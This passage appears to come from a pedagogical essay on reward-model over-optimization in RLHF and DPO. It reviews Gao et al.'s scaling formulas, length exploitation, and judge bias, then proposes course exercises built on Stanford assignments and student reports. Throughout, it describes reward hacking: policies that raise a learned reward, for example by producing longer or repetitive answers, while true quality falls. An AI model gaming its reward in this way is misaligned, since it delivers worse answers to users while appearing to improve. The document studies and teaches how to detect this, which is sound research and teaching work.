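Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many judgments. In the 2020 summarization experiments, labelers compared summaries from policies at different distances from the SFT model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

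Gao and colleagues wanted enough measurements to fit a formula, so they replaced the labelers with a program:

1. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the "gold" reward model.
2. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
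4. They optimized a policy against one of these smaller models (the proxy), using either PPO or best-of-n selection.
5. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

Gold scores require only computing time, so the researchers could measure "true" quality as often as they liked. But the measure is itself a reward model. Out of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy selected one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The setup also can't detect when human labels don't match what people really want.

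The results fit two simple curves. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is the average gold score, with the starting policy at 0:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own fitted constants α and β, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. In both formulas, the β term eventually lowers quality. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. The examples in the table use made-up constants, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

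| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |
| Example: KL at the peak | 4 | 20 |
| Example: score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Example: KL at which the gain is gone | 16 | 148 |

For best-of-n, the gold score reaches its maximum at a distance of α / 2β. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives this expression as the maximum score. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

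Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which means quality held up for longer. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL at which quality peaked.

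Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, as early stopping would. This goes against the usual explanation of the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, though they warn that the result could depend heavily on their settings.

Ordinary noise in the reward model wouldn't cause the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores two points above the mean then has an expected quality one point above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but picking higher-scoring responses still improves quality on average. For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to break down on unusual responses. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better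 in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### How far best-of-n selection moves a policy

Best-of-n changes no weights, but it defines a new policy, which gives high-scoring responses more probability. Its KL divergence from the original has a short derivation. Rank all possible responses by reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the original policy, u is spread evenly. The highest of n samples has density n u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

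KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is about 1.84 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n Gao and colleagues tried.

Many papers give the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base model as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is much smaller than 1. This condition is reasonable for a paragraph of text sampled at ordinary temperature, but not for one-word answers.

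Beirami and colleagues also prove that the response selected from n samples beats a single ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as scored by the reward used for selection. With 16 samples, a student could therefore see a win rate of up to 94% by the reward model's scores, even if human raters did not prefer the selected responses.

With the made-up constants above, the true gain is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 around n = 148, and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. A student who stops at 16 samples would see quality lag behind the reward but not fall. With a worse reward model, the fall starts sooner. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the gain would peak at 0.50 with about six samples and drop to 0.44 by n = 16.

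### DPO over-optimizes too

DPO might be expected to avoid reward hacking because it has no separate reward model to exploit and trains on no new responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each combination, they tried seven values of the KL-penalty β to vary how far the policy could drift. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

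For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With small values of β, which allow the most drift, the models typically did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization, especially with IPO. A smaller test with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH data showed similar trends.

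Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to these results, using the win rate in place of the gold score. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls, but not which of the two formulas DPO follows.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) examines how DPO affects response length. In the HH data, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but Pythia 2.8B produced answers about twice as long on average after DPO, well outside the usual range of the data. With β = 0.1, answer length almost doubled within the first 10% of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, and after that only length and KL divergence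 kept growing.

This looks much like the failure of a separate reward model, and Park and colleagues found a matching pattern in the implicit reward. On responses from the preference data, it had little or no correlation with length. On the DPO model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variation. A student who tested the implicit reward only on the preference data would have missed this. Part of the correlation probably comes from how the implicit reward is computed. It sums log ratios over tokens, and these are positive on average for the policy's own samples, so longer answers tend to score higher even if training taught the policy nothing about length.

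Park and colleagues correct for length by adding α(length of chosen − length of rejected) to the margin inside the DPO loss. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5, so its weight in the first update falls from 0.50 to 0.38. A pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens shorter gets a weight of 0.62. In a two-pass run on HH with a larger α, the corrected model ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different correction shortened responses by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

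Correcting for length doesn't eliminate over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues tried Park's correction on summaries, and the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. They suggest the correction may even have made over-optimization worse.

Whether any of this counts as reward hacking depends partly on the definition. Rafailov and colleagues say that the term isn't well defined for DPO and attribute the decline to a loss that leaves the probabilities of unjudged responses undetermined. "Over-optimization" is the safer word because a student can observe that more training made the responses worse without identifying a reward that the policy exploited.

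### What a DPO student has to measure

The training curves won't show the decline, because DPO software logs implicit rewards for the stored chosen and rejected responses, and the margin between them can keep growing while the model gets worse. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between win rate and either the loss or implicit-reward accuracy at a given model size. Averaging the implicit reward over new samples doesn't help either, because that only gives β times the KL divergence.

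Students can still use the KL divergence as a horizontal axis. They can sample responses from several saved versions of the model, estimate the divergence from the responses' log ratios, and plot win rates from an outside judge against it. This gives DPO a rough equivalent of Gao's curves.

The judge may share the policy's bias toward length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the instruction given to GPT-4 Turbo, asking it to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

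The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero predicts what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

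If DPO raises the raw win rate by fifteen points and the length-controlled win rate by two, most of the apparent improvement is probably length. The length correction doesn't adjust for other habits that a judge might like, so students still have to read the answers. In *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes for Stanford's CS224R, Liu warns that both RLHF and DPO can make answers more deferential or full of lists without making them more correct.

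| | Two-stage pipeline | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | Reward rises while the judged win rate falls | Win rate falls in later versions or at smaller β, though the loss may still improve |
| Length exploitation | Little reward gain remains among answers of similar length | Answers outgrow those in the data, and the raw win rate rises much more than the length-controlled one |
| Drift from the reference model | KL on the policy's samples, usually logged already | KL on the policy's samples, which students must generate |

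CS336 students report both raw and length-controlled win rates, so they have a good chance of noticing length exploitation. They are less likely to notice over-optimization, because their handout requires AlpacaEval only on the model they save. The handout uses HH with β = 0.1. With the same combination, Park and colleagues saw Pythia 2.8B's win rate peak in the first tenth of a pass through the data. The students' 8-billion-parameter model may well peak later, but to find out, they would have to evaluate a few earlier versions or repeat the run with two or three values of β.

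With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a drop of four points between these evaluations could easily be chance.

### Misleading scores in current training

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) still lists over-optimization among the risks of learned rewards, and recommends training several reward models and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Lambert writes that companies now seem to use RLHF mainly as "a performance tool for capturing users' interests" and less for safety. If that is right, companies have a commercial incentive to accept answers that please users without helping them, even though such answers are a technical failure.

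Training on checkable answers doesn't require a learned reward, but a rising score can still mislead. Lambert describes experiments in which models improved on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards. He attributes the gains to overlap between the training data and the tests, and calls such contamination a substantial confounder in early work on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. This isn't reward hacking, since a policy can't exploit a random reward. But students in CS336 and at NYU train a Qwen 2.5 model on math, so they have good reason to ask whether their reward caused the improvement they measured.

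Contamination can affect a DPO evaluation too. Lambert reports that UltraFeedback, a popular preference data set, overlaps with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. If a student trains on UltraFeedback and reports gains on TruthfulQA, the test is a less independent check than it seems.

### Bugs that look like reward hacking

An instructor could reply that students won't see any of this in a small PPO run, because a bug will ruin the run first. PPO does offer many chances for failure, even to experienced researchers. When Singhal and colleagues penalized long responses or left them out of training, the reward failed to rise in four of six combinations of method and data set.

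Those failures look different from reward hacking because the reward stays flat. The more troublesome bugs produce a rising reward and bad text. For example, if a bug teaches a policy never to end its responses, a student could mistake this for length exploitation. Rescoring saved responses with a separate script and reading the ones with the highest rewards would catch many such errors.

Too little data causes another kind of failure. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A class that trains a reward model on 500 pairs may end up with a PPO policy that optimizes noise. Even with correct code, students would learn little about how optimizing a reasonably good reward goes wrong.

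Small models can show genuine reward hacking, however. In two runs by Huang and colleagues, 1-billion-parameter models earned high rewards but wrote poor summaries. Singhal and colleagues got their clearest results with a 7-billion-parameter model and adapters, which is large for homework but modest for research. Nobody seems to have counted how often student runs fail for each reason.

The objection is a good reason not to require every student to produce reward hacking with their own PPO code, but a much weaker reason not to teach with a measured reward. Best-of-n selection needs no policy updates, so PPO bugs can't affect it, and students can use it to see a reward model's score diverge from a judge's opinion.

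## Exercises that put the missing parts back

Two Stanford courses have asked students to run DPO and to train a policy against a learned reward. CS234 does this with a simulated robot, and CS224R did it in 2025 with a small language model. Neither assignment would fit easily into a general language-model course, but an instructor could borrow parts of both to extend an ordinary DPO homework.

### A robot with a known reward

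In the winter 2025 version of Stanford's CS234 assignment, students train Hopper, the one-legged robot, in three ways:

1. They run PPO on the true reward with three random seeds, with and without a rule that ends the episode when the robot leaves a "healthy" state (roughly, when it falls).
2. They fit a reward model to pairs of short clips and run PPO against it with three seeds.
3. They run SFT and DPO on preference data, again with three seeds each.

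A PPO run on the true reward takes up to 90 minutes. If the runs on the learned reward take as long, the nine PPO runs need up to 13.5 hours.

The most useful plot, from the second part, shows the policy's return under both the learned reward and the original one. Students say whether the two returns correlate. If the learned return rises while the original return falls, the policy is over-optimizing the learned reward. Students can see this without a judge because the simulator computes the true reward exactly, whereas language-model experiments can only approximate it with a larger reward model.

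Students also watch five pairs of clips, decide whether they agree with the labels, and say whether they would trust a reward learned from them. In Stanford's 2024 version, each clip had 25 time steps and lasted 0.2 seconds, so judging the labels must have been close to guesswork. The 2025 clips have 200 time steps and play at a fifth of the speed, so each lasts 8 seconds.

One written question is whether enough preference pairs would let students recover the original reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they could recover it only up to an additive constant. A clip's reward is the sum over its 200 steps, so adding a constant c to every step adds 200c to both clips and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The constant can matter a great deal for Hopper if a fall ends the episode. A large positive constant rewards staying upright without hopping anywhere, and a large negative one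 makes it best to fall over at once.

DPO was designed for a single prompt and response, so the assignment treats the robot's current observation as the prompt and a sequence of future actions as the response. The policy predicts a whole sequence, performs only the first action, and then predicts again. Students compare the returns with those from PPO and watch ten episodes of the SFT and DPO policies side by side. The handout warns that both policies "may not look great", because they learn from a small amount of offline data without interacting with the environment.

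Comparing PPO with DPO in this way is unfair to DPO, because PPO gets hours of new experience in the simulator while DPO gets a fixed data set. A lower return therefore doesn't show that the DPO loss is worse. An instructor could fix this with little extra work by using the simulator's true reward to label new clips from the DPO policy and having students run DPO again on those clips.

### A language model with two kinds of reward

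The spring 2025 default project in Stanford's CS224R comes closer to what a language-model course needs. Students start with SFT on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and then apply DPO and RLOO to two tasks.

The first task is following instructions. Students run DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. They also train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same pairs and use it to score responses for RLOO.

The other task is Countdown, the number puzzle that NYU also uses. Students have to make their own preference pairs for DPO by sampling two responses to each prompt from the SFT model, scoring them with a rule, and dropping ties. If the model solved every puzzle with a probability of 0.3, 42% of prompts would yield one right and one wrong answer. At 0.05, fewer than 10% would. The rule also gives some credit for a readable answer, so some pairs of wrong answers get different scores and are kept. Staff advise students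 to revisit this step once they know how good their SFT model is.

For RLOO, students implement this gradient estimate for k responses to one prompt:

(1/k) Σᵢ [R(yᵢ) − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ R(yⱼ)] ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The expression in square brackets is the advantage. Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong answer, and 0 for no answer. Four responses with rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 get advantages of 0.93, −0.27, −0.27 and −0.40. If the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the readable answers get advantages of 0.03 each and the other response gets −0.10, so a model that can't solve the puzzle still learns the format. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

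Staff expect a win rate of at least 60% on UltraFeedback and a score of at least 0.3 on Countdown. The win rate is measured against Qwen's instruction-tuned model of the same size, and Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, judges the responses. Each student gets $100 in cloud credits for the homework and project together, which staff estimate will buy more than 200 hours of GPU time. The project is worth half the course grade, and up to three students can work on it together. Few general courses could devote that much work and computing to preference learning.

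Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the project has been adjusted since spring 2025, and student reports suggest how. Li's *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown* describes the default pipeline as SFT, then IPO on ready-made Countdown pairs, then RLOO with a rule-based reward. Students apparently no longer have to train a reward model or make their own pairs. If so, the only assignment in the sample that combined DPO with a learned reward for a language model dropped both within a year.

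### What students measured

Three reports give scores for every stage. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning* (Han and Zhang, 2025) covers both tasks. *Preference Optimization and Curriculum RLOO for Countdown Reasoning* (Li and Sarvesh) follows the 2026 pipeline.

| Report | Measure | SFT | DPO or IPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhang | Win rate on 200 prompts | 49.5%, 57.5% | 60.5%, 66.5% | 69.5%, 53.5%, 53.0% |
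| Sarvesh | Average reward on 50 puzzles | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.617 |
| Li | Correct answers on 50 puzzles | 33.8% | 35.3% | 47.8% |

Han and Zhang's paired figures are for full training and for low-rank adapters. Their three RLOO figures come from three different reward models. RLOO beat DPO with the best reward model and lost to it with the other two, so a team that tried only one reward model could have drawn the opposite conclusion. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The lead of 69.5% over 66.5% could therefore be chance, but the gap of 16 points between reward models is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Han and Zhang noticed that their best RLOO model sometimes repeated phrases, which they attribute to overfitting the reward, but the judge still gave that model the highest win rate.

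The average reward in Sarvesh's first RLOO run stayed near 0.4, about the same as with IPO. The cause was the importance weight, which is a response's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. The weight is a product over tokens, so it reaches 2.7 if each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely. Limiting the weight to between 0.5 and 2 raised the average reward to about 0.6.

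Sarvesh also sampled 16 responses to every puzzle. RLOO raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt from 26% to 64%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts was 76% both before and after. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, but did not learn to solve more of them. This is expected of a method that explores only by sampling from its own policy. The share of responses without a readable answer also rose from 9% to 18%, which was not visible in the average reward.

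Li compared several settings for IPO. Four of six runs that started from the course's SFT model ended with a lower share of correct answers than that model. The differences are small, though. A score near 35% on 50 puzzles, with eight samples each, has a standard error of 2.4 to 6.7 points, depending on how much the puzzles vary in difficulty.

Scores from different reports are even harder to compare. Billy Gao's *SFT, DPO & RLOO on UltraFeedback & Countdown with Off-Policy Replay* lists an UltraFeedback score of 0.61 at the poster session and 0.1125 in the final submission. The evaluation evidently became harder, since the target fell from 0.30 to 0.10, but Gao also changed the training settings between the two.

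None of the four reports gives results for repeated seeds. The 2026 RLOO runs also started from the IPO model, so their scores include the benefit of that earlier stage. Those runs used the same rule for training and grading. The reports are good evidence that students can get RLOO working on a half-billion-parameter model and useful evidence about what goes wrong, but weak evidence about whether DPO or RLOO is better at learning from preferences.

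### A sequence that starts from a finished DPO homework

The following sequence is a proposal that no course in the sample assigns in full and nobody has tested in a class, but nearly every part comes from an existing assignment or experiment. It assumes students have a half-billion-parameter SFT model, a DPO model trained from it, and several thousand preference pairs. The token counts assume responses of 256 tokens.

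| Step | New code | Tokens to generate | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit a reward model to the same pairs | New output layer, changed loss | None | An explicit reward |
| 2. Compare it with the implicit reward | Sampling and scoring scripts | 819,200 | A test of both rewards on new responses |
| 3. Select the best of n responses | Sorting, calls to a judge | None | Visible reward hacking |
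| 4. Label new pairs and repeat DPO | Script that writes a data file | 512,000 | Feedback on the policy's own responses |
| 5. Replace DPO with RLOO | Advantages, KL penalty, training loop | 1 to 26 million | Reinforcement learning from scores |

The first step adds one training run that needs about as much memory as DPO. Students start again from the SFT model so that both rewards have the same origin. They should see held-out accuracy climb well above 50%, and the 60% that Carnegie Mellon requires is a reasonable pass mark. A homework with 500 pairs has too little data for this, judging by the results of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

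For the second step, students first score held-out pairs with both rewards. The difference in accuracy may be only a few points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is 3.4 points with 200 pairs and 1.1 points with 2,000. A larger test set takes little extra compute because scoring stored responses requires no generation.

Students then sample 16 responses to each of 200 new prompts from the SFT model, which accounts for the 819,200 tokens. They look for pairs of responses to the same prompt that the two rewards rank differently. Both rewards were trained on the same labels, so these differences come from how they generalize. Two students could each judge the same twenty pairs without knowing which reward preferred which response. They would learn which reward they agree with more and how often they disagree with each other. They can't learn the second from homework whose labels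 are generated by a rule.

The same samples are enough for best-of-n selection. Students choose the response with the highest reward from sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and ask an outside judge to score the choices. They can get a smoother curve by averaging over every possible set. If a student draws four of 16 responses at random, the response with the highest reward of the 16 is selected 25% of the time, the second-highest 20% and the third-highest 16%. Weighting the judge's scores by these probabilities gives the expected result for n = 4 without further sampling. Scoring all 3,200 responses would use a small part of the 100,000 free calls to Nemotron that CS224R staff mentioned in 2025.

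The reward must rise with n, but the judge's score should rise more slowly and may level off or fall. If 16 samples aren't enough to show a gap, students can repeat the selection with a worse reward model, trained on perhaps 2,000 pairs. If the winners are mostly long, students can subtract a small penalty per token and sort again. Hellman used a length penalty against wordy answers in a CS224R project, *Default Project*.

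Countdown makes a good contrast because its scorer is always right. Han and Zhang raised their SFT model's score from 0.37 to 0.811 by using a checker to select among its answers, with the best results at ten samples. If every sample had an independent 37% chance of being correct, ten samples would solve 99% of the puzzles. The model must therefore have had almost no chance of solving some of them, and selection can't help when none of the samples is correct.

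### Training on new responses

In the fourth step, students sample two responses from their DPO model to each of 1,000 prompts:

1,000 prompts × 2 samples × 256 tokens = 512,000 tokens

At an assumed speed of 5,000 tokens per second, this takes less than two minutes. Students then use the reward model from the first step to choose the better response in each pair, and continue DPO on these labeled pairs with their existing code. They should keep the SFT model as the reference and train a second copy of the DPO model on stored pairs for the same number of updates. Otherwise they can't tell whether an improvement came from the new responses or just from more training.

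The loss won't start at 0.693 this time, because the policy has already moved away from the reference model. The starting accuracy shows how often the implicit reward agrees with the explicit one on the policy's own responses.

Many of the new labels will be close calls. If the reward model's scores differ by only 0.1, they imply a 52.5% chance that the label is right. Billy Gao trained only on UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by at least 2, and students could set a similar minimum to suit their reward model's scale. They should judge the outcome with something other than the reward model that made the labels. Training on 1,000 pairs in batches of 64 gives only 16 updates, so students may see no difference at all. Batches of eight would give them 125 updates.

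RLOO looks like a big change from this, but with two samples it is surprisingly close to DPO. For k = 2, the estimate becomes

½ (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) (∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x))

A DPO update on the same pair is the same difference of gradients multiplied by a different number. Students can use this to test their code. If they compute both updates for one pair, before the optimizer rescales them, the two must point in the same direction whenever the chosen response has the higher R.

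The weight in front of each method's gradient shows how the method uses a score. To include the KL penalty, students subtract the implicit reward r̂ from the reward model's score r, so that R = r − r̂. The RLOO weight is then half the difference between the reward gap and the implicit margin. With a reward gap of 1 and a margin of 0.3, the weight is 0.35. If the margin grows to 1.2, the weight becomes −0.1 and the update narrows the margin. DPO would keep widening the margin on that pair, though by ever smaller amounts.

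After this test, students can increase k to four, as Billy Gao did, or to eight. One pass over 1,000 prompts with four samples per prompt takes about a million tokens. Sarvesh's run had 100 updates, each with 128 prompts and eight samples per prompt. At the same sample length, that would take about 26 million tokens, 51 times as many as the fourth step. Li's final run of 500 steps took 6.5 hours on one 24 GB GPU.

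Students also need to check that the responses come from the current policy. Fast generation software keeps its own copy of the weights, and in one of Li's runs that copy was never updated. The policy drifted so far from it that about 30% of batches hit the limit on importance weights. Reloading the weights every 25 steps reduced this to about 5%, and each reload took less than a second. The run with outdated weights scored a little higher after 300 steps (44.0% against 40.3%), but that may be chance. The simplest choice for a class is to reload the weights before every batch and take one update per batch, which makes importance weights unnecessary.

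Students should plot the reward, KL divergence and response length during training, and have the outside judge score a few saved versions of the policy. If the reward rises while the judge's score falls, they have produced reward hacking with their own reward model and can read the responses that caused it. They can also compare the final policy with the one from the fourth step. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest the two should be fairly close, so a very large gap is a good reason to look for a bug.

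The first three steps probably teach the most for the effort in a general course. They don't update the policy, so an unstable run can't ruin them, and they could fit into one extra homework. The fourth is worth adding if there is another week, because the training code already exists. RLOO could be optional, or an instructor could hand out the logs and saved responses from a finished run for students to analyze. None of the steps adds deliberate exploration, which CS224R lists among its possible extensions.

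Instructors should be careful about grading these exercises by win rate. With 200 prompts, a model whose true win rate is 57% would reach a 60% threshold about one time in five. It would be fairer to grade students on the controls they ran, the responses they read, and how well they explain a disagreement between the reward model and the judge.
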